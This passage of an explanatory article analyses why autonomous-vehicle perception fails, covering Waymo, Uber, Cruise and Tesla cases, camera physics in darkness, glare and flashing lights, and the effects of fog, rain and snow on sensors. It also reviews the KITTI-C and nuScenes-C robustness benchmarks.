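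If the sequence is right, the software detected the officer and interpreted his signal correctly, but did not retain the instruction to wait. A tracker can predict a hidden officer's position for a while, but retaining his instruction is more important. The software has to keep that instruction even if it loses track of him, and standard tracking scores would not show whether it had. In the Cruise crash, the software similarly failed to keep track of a person. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November.

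### Failed steps and missing evidence

| Case | Conditions | Step that failed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Night, street lighting, pedestrian with bicycle away from a crosswalk | Identification, then prediction; braking rules added delay | History kept, braking delay removed, Volvo's emergency braking left on |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Pedestrian thrown into the car's path, then underneath it | Detection and tracking after impact, localisation, decision to move | Permits suspended, operations paused |
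| Waymo, towed pickup, 2023 | Pickup towed backwards at an angle | Prediction | Software update |
| Waymo, utility pole, 2024 | Pole inside the road area of an alley | Identification (damage score), map | Software and map updates |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | Bus stopped with red lights flashing | Decision, or tracking of the bus's signals | Software update; NHTSA inquiry into whether it failed |
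| Waymo, flood, 2026 | Flooded road with a 40 mph limit | Decision, perhaps with uncertain depth | Restrictions on where and when cars drive |
| Waymo, construction zones, spring 2026 | Freeway ramps and lanes closed for work | Identification, decision, or both | Software update; closed-lane entries continued |
| Waymo, closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | Not established | No freeway trips |
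| Waymo, hand signals, 2026 | Officer temporarily hidden from the car | Persistence of an instruction | Software update |

Only the Tempe row is based on a published record of what the software computed. Exponent had detailed data from Cruise, but the public version of its analysis is redacted. Waymo's defect reports are even shorter, and in those on the pickup, the pole, the flood and the construction zones, Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank or entered "not reported".

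Because of these omissions, outsiders cannot sort the cases with confidence. If a car passes a ramp-closure sign, the camera may not have resolved the sign, the detector may have scored it just below the threshold, or the planner may have received a correct warning and ranked it too low. The remedy could be a better camera, more training data or a changed rule, and a sentence about "failing to recognize" a zone is not enough to determine which was needed. The reports also omit how many similar situations the same software handled correctly, so they cannot support a failure rate. Waymo says that its cars outperform comparable human drivers and greatly reduce injury crashes, but this claim cannot be checked against the recalls because they contain no mileage.

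Any company can check its own software for Uber's error by changing an object's class halfway through a recording and seeing whether the software keeps the object's predicted path. Other developers can't write an equivalent test for the ramp-closure signs in Phoenix because nobody outside Waymo has enough information.

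## Why do darkness, glare and flashing lights cause objects to be missed?

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove under the trailer of a truck that was turning left across a highway near Williston, Florida. The impact tore off the car's roof and killed the driver. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system for steering and speed control, and neither he nor the car braked. Tesla first blamed the light, stating that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed "the white side of the tractor trailer against a brightly lit sky" (The Daily Beast, *driver killed in self driving car crash*, 2016).

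The official investigations give that explanation little support. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) describes a clear day with the sun high and behind the car, and cites a witness who said glare was not a problem. The car's data contained no sign that its software had registered the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. Nobody can check the camera's view, because the only images investigators recovered came from an earlier, unrelated event. The agency concluded that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck".

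According to NHTSA (2017), the car's camera and radar had to agree before it would brake automatically. The camera's classifier had been trained on a large set of images of the backs of vehicles, so it was not designed to recognize the side of a trailer. The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers about their automatic emergency braking up to the 2016 model year, and none had designed it for crossing traffic. The agency also tested a Tesla and a Mercedes against a realistic dummy vehicle. Both cars avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively when the dummy crossed its path. The system could therefore fail to brake for a crossing vehicle even without a bright sky behind it.

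Still, the design doesn't fully explain why the car failed to brake. According to the NTSB, its cruise control could also brake for an object that the camera had detected in its path but could not classify, if the radar detected it too. It did not do so, which suggests that at least one of the sensors failed to detect the trailer across the lane. The camera may have missed it because of low contrast. The sun's position rules out direct glare, but it also means that sunlight was falling on the side of the trailer that faced the car, and a brightly lit white surface can look almost the same as a bright sky.

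### How light limits a camera

During each exposure, a pixel collects photons, the particles that make up light, and converts them into electrons. The number of electrons becomes the pixel's brightness. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects $N$ of them on average will vary by about $\sqrt{N}$ from one exposure to the next. This variation is photon noise. If pixels on an object collect $N_o$ photons and pixels on the background collect $N_b$, the difference between them, measured against the noise, is

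$$\frac{|N_b - N_o|}{\sqrt{N_b + N_o}}$$

Suppose a coat reflects 20% less light than the wall behind it. In daylight, a pixel might collect 10,000 photons from the wall and 8,000 from the coat, a difference of 15 times the noise. At night the counts might be 100 and 80, a difference of only 1.5 times the noise. The detector receives an image in which random speckle is nearly as strong as the edge of the coat.

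A neural network can combine evidence from many pixels, so it can detect a large, nearby pedestrian despite noise that would hide a small, distant one. Where headlights are the only light, distance also reduces the light each pixel collects. A pedestrian twice as far away covers only a quarter as many pixels, and each of those pixels collects about a quarter as many photons, because the headlight beam has spread over four times the area by the time it reaches her.

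A longer exposure collects more light but smears anything that moves across the image. The nuScenes front camera has about 20 pixels per degree near the centre of its view. If the car is turning at 20 degrees per second, a 30-millisecond exposure smears the whole scene across 12 pixels, while a pedestrian half a metre wide at 40 m spans only about 14 pixels. Cutting the exposure to 1 millisecond reduces the smear to less than half a pixel, but also reduces the light to a thirtieth. Amplifying the signal brightens the image but also amplifies the noise.

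Scenes that contain both very bright and very dark areas cause a different problem. A pixel can hold only so many electrons, and its electronics add a few electrons of noise even in complete darkness. The ratio between the two is the camera's dynamic range, which engineers usually give in decibels (dB):

$$\text{Dynamic range} = 20 \log_{10}\frac{\text{capacity}}{\text{noise in darkness}}$$

A pixel that can hold 10,000 electrons and has 5 electrons of noise has a dynamic range of 2,000 to 1, or 66 dB. An oncoming headlight might be 100,000 times as bright as the dark coat of a pedestrian next to it, a range of 100 dB. If the exposure is just short enough for the headlight to fill its pixels, the coat produces a tenth of an electron per pixel and disappears in the noise. If the exposure is long enough to give the coat 100 electrons per pixel, the headlight delivers a thousand times what its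 pixels can hold. Some cameras combine a long and a short exposure to cover such scenes, but a moving object is in a slightly different place in each, so its edges can appear doubled.

A saturated pixel is full and gives the same maximum value however much more light arrives, so surfaces of different brightness can look identical. If a bright sky would produce 12,000 electrons per pixel and a white trailer 11,000, pixels that hold only 10,000 record 10,000 for both, and the edge of the trailer disappears. Halving the exposure gives 6,000 and 5,500, a difference of nearly five times the noise, so the edge is detectable again. Processing cannot restore a difference that the pixels did not store, even if the software works from raw photon counts, as Tesla says its software does. Contrast can also be too low without saturation. If the trailer is only 1% darker than the sky, a sky pixel and a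 trailer pixel differ by about half the noise even at the halved exposure, so the detector has to combine many pixels along the edge to find it.

Glare also makes objects harder to detect outside the saturated area. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) explains that light from a strong source scatters inside the lens and leaves flare in the image, even if the source is just outside the frame. Coatings reduce flare but don't eliminate it. Suppose that flare adds 400 photons to each of the night-time pixels above, so that the wall gives 500 and the coat 480. The difference is still 20, but it is now only 0.6 times the noise, which has risen from 13 to 31. Software can make the picture look clearer by subtracting an even haze, but the extra noise remains.

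### Detection that comes too late

Poor light often delays detection instead of preventing it, and at speed a delay can be just as bad. A car travelling at speed $v$, with a delay $t$ before braking and a deceleration $a$, needs a stopping distance of

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car moving at 27 m/s (97 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², travels 13.5 m before braking begins and another 52 m before it stops, or about 66 m in total. If the software first detects a pedestrian at 50 m, only 36.5 m are left when braking begins, and the car hits her at about 15 m/s (53 km/h).

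A pedestrian 66 m away is hard to detect at night. In the nuScenes camera's image, an adult at that distance is only 29 pixels tall, and headlights alone put about an eleventh as much light on her as they would at 20 m. The task is far easier at lower speeds. A car travelling at 40 km/h needs only about 14 m to stop, so it doesn't have to detect pedestrians from as far away.

### Reflective clothing and automatic braking

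Kidd and Spivey (2025) used that lower speed in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, an experiment by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. They drove three 2023 cars at an adult mannequin on a crosswalk at night. All three braking systems used cameras, and two also used radar. The mannequin crossed from either side of the road in one of four outfits: black clothing, white clothing, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips 3 cm wide on the limbs and major joints. Street lighting at the crosswalk was 0, 10 or 20 lux, a measure of the light falling on a surface. The US Federal Highway Administration recommends 20 lux for crosswalks. The cars used low beams, except in extra runs with high beams and black clothing.

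The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of 167 runs, but the average hides an enormous difference between them:

| | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 55 | 59 | 53 |
| Runs that ended in a collision | 84% | 88% | 2% |
| Average speed reduction, all runs | 22% | 41% | 98% |
| Black clothing, no street light, low beams | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black clothing, no street light, high beams | 40% | 68% | 100% |
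| Reflective jacket, low beams | 0% | 53% to 62% | 100% |
| Reflective strips, low beams | 0% | 0% | 100% in all runs but one |

The Mazda shows the effect of the strips most clearly. With 20 lux of street light and plain black clothing, it cut its speed by 84% on average. When the mannequin wore the strips over the same black clothing in the same light, the car did not slow down at all. There was enough light to detect the body, and adding bright material to it removed the response. The Honda also slowed for plain black clothing at 10 and 20 lux but never for the jacket or the strips. (With no street light and low beams it ignored plain black too, so the clothing made no difference there.)

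Reflective strips send headlight beams back towards the car, so they look very bright to a driver. Strips on the joints also show how a person's limbs move, and people are good at recognising a walker from a few moving points. A detector that relies on the shapes in each image may not benefit from this movement. The short, bright bars with darkness between them may look more like a fence or a road marker than the people in its training images. Kidd and Spivey tentatively suggest something similar, that the systems registered separate segments instead of a complete human form. Exposure might also contribute, if the strips saturate their pixels or make the camera darken the rest of the picture. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because nobody had access to the software.

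Brighter clothing sometimes helped the Mazda. On an unlit road, the car cut its speed by 53% with the jacket instead of 30%, but at 20 lux the jacket did worse than plain black. Not all camera systems have this problem, since the Forester stopped for the mannequin in every run but one. Its system compares the views of two cameras to measure distance, which may help it find an upright object without first recognising a person, although the experiment did not test that.

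Three models are too few to represent the cars on the road, and Kidd and Spivey ran no tests of statistical significance. They also stopped testing a combination early if a car repeatedly failed to respond or repeatedly slowed almost to a stop, so some combinations count more than others in the collision rates. But two popular cars never responded to the strips, which is hard to dismiss as chance. In IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the institute's president called it "untenable" that safety clothing might make people harder to recognise. The experiment did not test strips on fluorescent material, which road workers usually wear and which might preserve the human outline.

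Crash records point to the same weakness in the dark. Earlier IIHS research, cited by Kidd and Spivey, found that automatic braking for pedestrians reduces the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, but has no benefit on unlit roads at night. Nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in darkness. Kidd and Spivey recommend that testing organisations vary the clothes on their standardised mannequins. The same advice would apply to legal tests of braking at night.

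### Flashing emergency lights

Feldman and colleagues set out to explain 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. They fixed flashing lights to the roofs of ordinary cars and filmed them with the lights off, then on. They used the front cameras of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 and a car from an unnamed manufacturer, five cameras sold as driver-assistance devices, and a phone. They ran the video through four freely available detectors and found that a detector's confidence that a car is present rises and falls with the flashing, an effect they call PaniCar, also known as EpileptiCar.

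In the Tesla footage, confidence stayed above 0.9 while the lights were off. With the lights on, it repeatedly dropped below 0.4 in three of the four detectors. In the most extreme pair of images, one detector's score for the car was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on. An optical sensor showed that one set of lights pulsed about 1.3 times a second. The confidence scores of all four detectors rose and fell at the same rate, which is good evidence that the flashing caused the change. At 27 m/s, a car travels about 21 m per flash cycle.

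Red and blue lights together lowered detection confidence much more than blue lights alone. Across seven patterns of blue light, one of the detectors, Faster R-CNN, still gave the car a confidence above 0.9 in about 90% of images. With red and blue lights, the confidence was below 0.4 in 20% of images. Darkness made the effect worse. In a series of videos filmed from 5 m away as night fell, Faster R-CNN's lowest confidence was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in darkness. Flare explains this well, because the same added light changes a dark image much more than a bright one. Even 0.59 would pass many detection thresholds, so flashing lights don't always cause the detector to miss the car.

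Feldman and colleagues added three trackers, including Deep SORT and ByteTrack, and found that the dips in confidence remained, even though a tracker might be expected to bridge the gaps between flashes when the car is parked. They did not test whether a complete driving system would have lost the car or failed to brake.

They also tested four existing methods for removing flare. All four left average confidence below 0.6, and three added about 40 milliseconds or more per image. Their own method combines a faster flare filter with a detector retrained on night images with artificial flashes added. It raised the average confidence of one detector, YOLOv3, from 0.50 to 0.71 on real videos of emergency vehicles. The filter alone gave no improvement, and retraining alone gave 0.54. For Faster R-CNN, retraining alone achieved almost the whole gain, from 0.63 to 0.80. These figures measure only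 confidence in real vehicles, so a detector that had become more confident about everything would also score higher. The method needs a test of false alarms before anyone could trust it to operate brakes.

The biggest limitation of the research is that it used Tesla's camera but not Tesla's detector. Feldman and colleagues had no access to the crashed cars' software or the crash recordings, and no explanation of why the radar in those cars did not help. Their work shows that flashing lights can weaken common detectors, but not what caused any particular crash with a parked police car.

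The same caution applies to newer crashes. Digital Trends reports that on 13 October 2026 a Tesla entered a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, passed cones, flares and emergency lights, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he was asleep with Tesla's Full Self-Driving system switched on. Investigators have not confirmed that the system was active, or that the lights or any other visual problem contributed to the crash. NHTSA is separately investigating how Tesla's software copes with glare and other poor visibility.

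### Which pedestrians do detectors miss at night?

Pedestrian detectors are worse at detecting children than adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found clearly worse results for children, and *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) found that eight newer detectors still had a 20% higher miss rate for children than for adults. Lower brightness made the detectors worse overall and widened the gaps between groups.

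Size probably accounts for much of the difference between children and adults. Children tended to have smaller boxes, and so did the pedestrians that the detectors missed. At 66 m, a child 1.3 m tall would be about 23 pixels tall on the nuScenes camera, compared with 29 for the adult, which leaves the detector fewer pixels to combine to reduce the effect of noise. Comparing children and adults with boxes of equal height would show whether anything besides size matters, such as a shortage of children in the training images.

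The evidence on skin tone is mixed. *Bias Behind the Wheel* tested eight detectors and found that miss rates for people with lighter and darker skin differed by only 0.44% on average, with no statistically significant difference overall by day or by night. However, three of the four general-purpose detectors did show significant gaps, of 2.17% to 3.9%, while none of the four built specifically for pedestrians did.

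*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested one general-purpose detector on photographs that it darkened artificially. The detector performed worse for every skin tone as the images became darker. With equal numbers of images for each tone, it found people with lighter skin more often, but a second measure, based on confidence, showed no significant difference. Artificial darkening imitates night poorly because it lowers the brightness of a clean daytime image without reproducing the photon noise, headlights or long exposures of night photographs.

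Whether detectors miss people with darker skin more often at night depends on the detector and the measure. An adult's face 66 m away is only about 4 pixels tall on the nuScenes camera, so clothing affects the image far more than skin does. None of these studies directly compared the effects of clothing and skin, and none tested a complete car.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on street images and found that hiding a pedestrian's lower body reduced detection more than hiding the head or upper body. The study did not examine night separately, but low-beam headlights light the legs best, so an object that hides the legs at night may hide the most visible part of the pedestrian.

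Detectors perform poorly at night partly because labelled training images are scarce. People have to draw boxes around objects by hand, which is slow when the images are dark. *Automatic Labelling for Low-Light Pedestrian Detection* (2025) describes a method that finds pedestrians in infrared images, copies the boxes onto matching images from an ordinary camera, and trains a detector on those ordinary images. The resulting detectors performed about as well as ones trained on hand-drawn labels. Such training can teach a network to make better use of a faint outline, but it only teaches the network to guess when the ordinary image contains no trace of the person.

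## How do fog, rain, snow and dust affect cameras, lidar and radar?

Fog can hide a pedestrian from a camera at midday as thoroughly as darkness does at night, because most of the light reaching the lens has been scattered by the fog rather than reflected by the pedestrian. Lidar supplies its own light but also performs badly, because its pulses have to cross the fog twice. Radar waves pass through fog almost unchanged, but radar gives the least detailed picture of the three.

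### Cameras: lost contrast, drops and dirt

Fog is a cloud of water droplets, roughly 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre across, which scatter light, or knock it off its path. Some of the light from the pedestrian never reaches the camera. Meanwhile the droplets in between scatter daylight into the lens that never touched her. Koschmieder's law adds the two together:

$$I = J\,e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

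Here $I$ is the brightness the camera records, $J$ is the object's brightness in clear air, $A$ is the brightness of the fog and $d$ is the distance. The extinction coefficient $\beta$ measures how quickly the air removes light. Two surfaces at the same distance receive the same added fog light, so the difference in brightness between them shrinks to $e^{-\beta d}$ times its clear-air value.

Visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, so $\beta$ is $\ln 20$ (about 3) divided by the visibility. In fog with a visibility of 50 m, $\beta$ is about 0.06 per metre, and an object 40 m away keeps $e^{-2.4}$, or about 9%, of its contrast.

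Software can stretch the remaining 9% back to full contrast, but this also amplifies the noise. In clear daylight, a coat that reflected 20% less light than the wall behind it differed from the wall by 15 times the photon noise. At 40 m in this fog, if the fog is as bright as the wall, a pixel aimed at the wall collects 10,000 photons and one aimed at the coat collects about 9,820. That difference is only 1.3 times the noise, slightly worse than for the same coat at night with a hundredth of the light.

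Rain reduces contrast much less than fog does. A gram of water in raindrops 2 mm across blocks about a hundredth as much light as a gram in fog droplets 0.02 mm across, because larger drops have less total cross-section for their weight. Even if rainy air held three times as much water as the fog in the example, an object 40 m away would lose only about 7% of its contrast.

Most of the harm rain does to a camera must therefore come from its other effects. Other vehicles throw up spray, which is finer than rain and behaves more like fog. Wet roads reflect headlights and signs, and rain clouds darken the scene. Drops also land on the glass in front of the lens. A drop 3 mm across on a windscreen 10 cm from the camera covers about 1.7 degrees, or 34 pixels in the nuScenes front camera's image, which is slightly more than the height of an adult 60 m away. The drop is far out of focus, so it smears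 that part of the image instead of blacking it out. A wiper removes drops within a second or two, but dried mud can hide the same part of every frame until somebody cleans the glass.

Snow combines these problems. Flakes near the lens show up as large bright streaks, wet snow sticks to the glass, and snow on the ground covers lane markings and kerbs. Ground snow also puts pedestrians against a background that may be missing from the detector's training data, even though it doesn't block the camera's view of them.

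### Lidar: weaker echoes and false points

A lidar pulse loses light on the way to the object and again on the way back, so fog acts on it over twice the distance. Even in clear air the echo weakens with the square of the distance $R$, because the reflected light spreads out. Together:

$$P \propto \frac{e^{-2\beta R}}{R^2}$$

In the 50 m fog, the exponential factor for an object 40 m away is $e^{-4.8}$, so only 0.8% of the clear-air signal survives, not counting the loss with distance. This calculation assumes that fog removes the lidar's infrared light at the same rate as visible light. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) make the same assumption in *FogDrive*, a dataset of driving scenes from the CARLA simulator with three densities of simulated fog. The assumption is reasonable for thick fog, whose droplets are mostly larger than either wavelength, but less so for thin haze, whose particles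 are smaller.

The table uses the three *FogDrive* densities. The last column is the distance that a car at 97 km/h needed to stop.

| Visibility | Sensor | Surviving at 20 m | At 40 m | At 66 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165 m | Camera contrast | 70% | 49% | 30% |
| 165 m | Lidar signal | 49% | 24% | 9% |
| 100 m | Camera contrast | 55% | 30% | 14% |
| 100 m | Lidar signal | 30% | 9% | 2% |
| 50 m | Camera contrast | 30% | 9% | 2% |
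| 50 m | Lidar signal | 9% | 0.8% | 0.04% |

A more powerful laser helps very little because fog weakens the signal exponentially with distance. A lidar that can only just detect a dark car at 120 m in clear air can detect it at about 26 m in fog with 50 m visibility, and doubling the laser's power would add less than 4 m. Lidar can detect brighter surfaces from farther away. In the densest fog that Panwar and colleagues simulated, a lidar with a range of 120 m returned essentially nothing from beyond about 36 m.

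Fog also reflects some of the pulse straight back, which engineers call backscatter. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) describes the usual model, in which the received signal is the sum of a "hard" echo from the object and a "soft" echo from the droplets along the beam. The soft echo can be strong because it comes from nearby. Light returning from fog 5 m away has crossed only 10 m of fog and spread out much less than light returning from a car at 40 m, so the fog there can reflect about 4,300 times less than the car and still produce an equally strong echo. When the soft echo is stronger, the simulator that Panwar and colleagues used replaces the car's point with a false point closer to the sensor.

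A single snowflake is large enough to reflect a lidar pulse back to the sensor, so falling snow produces scattered false points around the vehicle. A wet road reflects pulses forwards like a mirror, so the lidar receives nothing from that patch of road. Water or dirt on the sensor's own window weakens every pulse on the way out and again on the way back, so a film that lets through 70% of the light leaves 49% of the signal.

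The same formulas apply to dust, but a cloud of it behind a truck can be dense in one place and absent a few metres away, so no single value of $\beta$ describes it. Many neighbouring pulses may also return from the near side of the cloud. The resulting points can resemble a solid surface and could make a car brake when there is no obstacle.

### Radar: long waves, coarse pictures

Automotive radar works at about 77 GHz, where the wavelength is about 4 mm. A typical fog droplet is a few hundred times smaller than that, and particles much smaller than a wavelength hardly disturb the wave. Panwar and colleagues therefore left the radar data in *FogDrive* unchanged in all three fogs. Lidar wavelengths are around a thousandth of a millimetre, smaller than most of the droplets, so the same fog blocks lidar light.

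Rain affects radar more than fog does. For particles much smaller than the wavelength, echo strength grows with the sixth power of the diameter, so a drop 100 times as wide as a fog droplet returns an echo about a trillion times as strong. This rule starts to lose accuracy for drops 2 mm wide, which is half a wavelength. Heavy rain therefore weakens a radar signal and adds unwanted echoes, known as clutter. Guardrails, drain covers and the road add clutter in any weather.

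Radar's long wavelength lets it penetrate fog but also limits its angular resolution. The narrowest angle an antenna can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. For a 4 mm wave and a 10 cm antenna, that is 0.04 radians, or 1.6 m at a distance of 40 m. A radar can't separate a pedestrian from a parked car closer to her than that, unless the two differ enough in speed or in distance from the radar. Resolving 20 cm at 40 m would take an antenna 80 cm wide.

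Radar waves can also reach an object or return from it by bouncing off a flat surface, such as a guardrail or a wet road. This is called multipath. The longer route can make a second, false object appear further away. The direct and reflected waves can also cancel each other. If the radar and a small target were both half a metre above a smooth, flat road, the echo would fade at distances of about 125 m, 63 m, 42 m and so on. A real car reflects from many heights at once, so its echo weakens at such distances but rarely vanishes.

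Radar can penetrate fog, but that alone does not ensure much better detection. When Panwar and colleagues added radar to a detector that already used a camera and lidar, average precision rose by only about 1 point out of 100 at each fog density, with the smallest gain in the densest fog. Their setup limited what radar could add, because the single forward-facing unit covered fewer than half of the labelled vehicles and the simulator did not model how strongly each object reflects radar signals.

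### At sea and in the air

Mild fog can be a severe problem at sea because ships need to detect objects at long distances. When visibility is 1 km, a car driver hardly has to slow down, because an object 66 m ahead keeps 82% of its contrast. A large ship may need to find a small boat 2 km away, where only about 0.25% of the contrast survives. Radar reaches that far, but with a common marine wavelength of 3 cm and an antenna 2 m wide, its resolution at that distance is about 30 m. Waves also return radar echoes, called sea clutter, and because waves move, measuring speed does not reliably separate them from a slow boat. Fibreglass and wooden boats reflect radar weakly and can disappear behind a swell. In clear weather, moving glints of sunlight on the water can saturate a camera's pixels around a boat. Spray also leaves salt on the camera's glass as it dries.

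Small drones cannot carry much weight, so many rely mainly on cameras, and their targets cover very few pixels. A person half a metre wide, seen from 100 m above, would span about 6 pixels of the nuScenes front camera, and fog with a visibility of 100 m would reduce the person's contrast to 5% of its original value. Another drone 30 cm wide would span about 3 pixels at the same distance. The rotors can also raise a cloud of dust or loose snow near the ground, where the drone needs its camera to land. These figures for ships and drones are calculated from the formulas above, not measured, and they leave out vibration, rolling and other sensor motion.

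### KITTI-C and nuScenes-C

The formulas predict how much signal reaches the sensor but not how well a neural network will detect objects from it, so researchers have to run detectors on bad-weather data. They can't choose when fog occurs, and a foggy drive never has the same cars in the same places as a clear one. Corruption benchmarks therefore add simulated weather and faults to clean recordings, so the two versions differ only in what was added.

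Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) built two of the best-known benchmarks in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*. They defined 27 types of corruption, each with five levels of severity: 4 of weather, 10 of sensor noise and faults, 3 of motion, 8 that alter the objects themselves and 2 that misalign camera and lidar. They applied all 27 to the validation recordings of nuScenes to make nuScenes-C. KITTI-C applies only 24 to those of KITTI, an older driving dataset, because the other three need timing, position or all-round data that KITTI lacks. For lidar, physical models simulate snow, rain and fog, and random noise added to points in the direction of the sun simulates strong sunlight. For cameras, visual effects added to the images simulate the same conditions.

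The detectors were trained on the original recordings. The table gives average precision out of 100, averaged over the five severities. The KITTI-C figures are for cars at moderate difficulty, and the nuScenes-C figures cover ten classes.

| Detector | Sensors | Clean | Snow | Rain | Fog | Sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **KITTI-C** | | | | | | |
| ImVoxelNet | Camera | 11.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 10.1 |
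| PointPillars | Lidar | 78.4 | 36.5 | 36.2 | 64.3 | 62.3 |
| PV-RCNN | Lidar | 84.4 | 52.4 | 51.6 | 79.5 | 79.9 |
| Focals Conv | Camera and lidar | 85.9 | 34.8 | 41.3 | 44.6 | 81.0 |
| **nuScenes-C** | | | | | | |
| BEVFormer | Camera | 41.7 | 5.7 | 25.0 | 32.8 | 41.7 |
| PointPillars | Lidar | 27.7 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 24.5 | 23.7 |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 59.3 | 55.9 | 56.1 | 43.8 | 54.2 |
| BEVFusion | Camera and lidar | 68.5 | 62.8 | 66.1 | 54.1 | 64.4 |

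Camera-only detectors do worst in simulated snow, where BEVFormer loses 86% of its clean score, compared with only 21% in fog. Lidar detectors hold up better, but the weather that harms them differs between the two benchmarks, KITTI-C and nuScenes-C. PointPillars, which was tested on both, loses more than half of its score in KITTI-C's simulated snow but almost none in nuScenes-C's.

Dong and colleagues think the difference arises because nuScenes contains bad weather such as rain, so its detectors have trained on some. The scoring rules probably contribute too. KITTI counts a car as found only if the predicted box overlaps the true one by at least 70% in three dimensions. A box with the right dimensions for a 4 m car fails that test if it is 0.8 m too far forward, but nuScenes would accept it at three of its four distance limits. Noise that shifts a box without hiding the car therefore lowers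 scores far more on KITTI-C.

The benchmarks also give conflicting results on whether combining sensors helps. On nuScenes-C, BEVFusion scores highest in the table in every kind of weather. On KITTI-C, Focals Conv starts slightly ahead of PV-RCNN but falls far below it in snow, rain and fog, even though it uses a camera as well as lidar. Dong and colleagues explain that weather corrupts both its inputs, so a bad image can lower the accuracy of a detector that would have worked well enough with the lidar points alone.

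BEVFormer loses no performance in simulated sunlight, even though a saturated pixel cannot record the edge of a vehicle. This is probably because the simulated sun rarely hides an object, and it is a reason to be cautious about these numbers. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* that the severity levels run from 1 to 5 without being tied to snowfall or visibility, so nobody can translate a score at level 3 into a rule about when a car should stop driving. And because the images and the lidar points get their fog from different methods, they may not represent the same fog.

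High scores can also come from training on the same corruptions used in the test. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), which introduced an earlier benchmark of 15 image corruptions, warned developers not to train on them because the benchmark was meant to measure performance on corruptions absent from training. Song and colleagues pretrained their image network on all the corruption types that Dong and colleagues define. Their detector scored 86.8 in KITTI-C's rain, compared with 56.8 using the same kind of network without that pretraining. The pretraining also included ordinary driving images, so not all of the gain comes from training on the corruptions, but the score of 86.8 is poor evidence of how the detector would perform in a kind of rain absent from its training.

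### Recordings in real weather

Real recordings avoid these artificial effects, but researchers can't control the conditions. Seeing Through Fog covers about 10,000 km of driving with cameras, lidar and radar in natural fog and snow. The Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions dataset has 7,000 frames recorded in snow. ACDC has 4,006 images taken in fog, rain and snow and at night, with matching clear-weather views, but it includes only camera data. K-Radar covers seven kinds of weather with lidar and 4D radar, which measures height as well as distance, direction and speed.

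In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five camera detectors only on clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large driving dataset, then tested them on fog, snow, rain and night images from ACDC. The detectors lost 0 to 3% of their clear-weather score in fog, 16 to 24% in snow, 19 to 35% in rain and 50 to 63% at night. The large loss in rain fits the idea that water in the air is only a small part of the problem.

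The overall score in fog is weak evidence that fog does little harm, because it is a plain average of four classes and the fog images contain only 23 buses. YOLO11m, the best detector in clear weather, happened to score higher on those 23 than on the buses in clear weather. Without the buses, its average in fog would be 2% below its clear-weather average instead of 1% above. On pedestrians, all five detectors scored 9 to 13% lower in fog than in clear weather, and 21 to 27% lower in rain.

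Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses only to the conditions, but their clear and bad-weather images come from two different datasets. Dong and colleagues had already warned that the effects of weather and place are hard to separate when datasets are recorded in different cities with different vehicles and sensors. In rain, the detectors lost 51 to 68% on buses but only 6 to 15% on cars. Rain may make buses that much harder to detect, or the buses in ACDC may look different from those in BDD100K. Labelling ACDC's matching clear images and testing the detectors on them would help show which explanation is right.

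The same detector design lost much more performance in simulated fog than in real fog. YOLOv8m lost 0.15% in ACDC's fog, while the version that Panwar and colleagues trained on clear simulated scenes lost 19% in their lightest fog and 61% in their densest. ACDC does not record how thick its fog was, and it may have been thin. Labelling could also explain part of the difference. The simulator labels vehicles up to 100 m away, however thick the fog is, but people labelling a foggy recording by eye may not draw a box around an object that the fog hides completely, in which case a detector isn't penalised for missing it.

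Comparing detection scores across real weather conditions can be misleading. In *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained several detectors on recordings of normal weather, rain and sleet from the K-Radar dataset. One of them, L4DR, which combines lidar with 4D radar, had a bird's-eye-view average precision for cars of 68.3 in normal weather, 81.3 in fog, 74.8 in light snow and 31.7 in heavy snow. Fog can't have improved the lidar, so the foggy scenes were presumably easier for another reason, such as fewer hidden cars.

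Li and colleagues also simulated three levels of snow on K-Radar's clear recordings. L4DR scored 34.2 in light simulated snow, 36.0 in medium and 34.2 in heavy, even though this version had trained on the light level. Real light snow had not measurably lowered its score. All three simulated levels affected it more like real heavy snow. Going from light to heavy snow more than halved the score in reality but made no difference in simulation.

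Training on the simulated weather transferred only partly to real weather. The version of L4DR trained on light simulated fog, snow and wet ground averaged 56.1 over six real conditions, against 65.4 for the version trained on real rain and sleet. Part of that gap exists because the second version had trained on two of the six conditions. Dong and colleagues, however, report that results on their simulated weather were consistent with results on real bad-weather data. Both findings can be true if simulation ranks detectors correctly but misestimates how much performance they lose.

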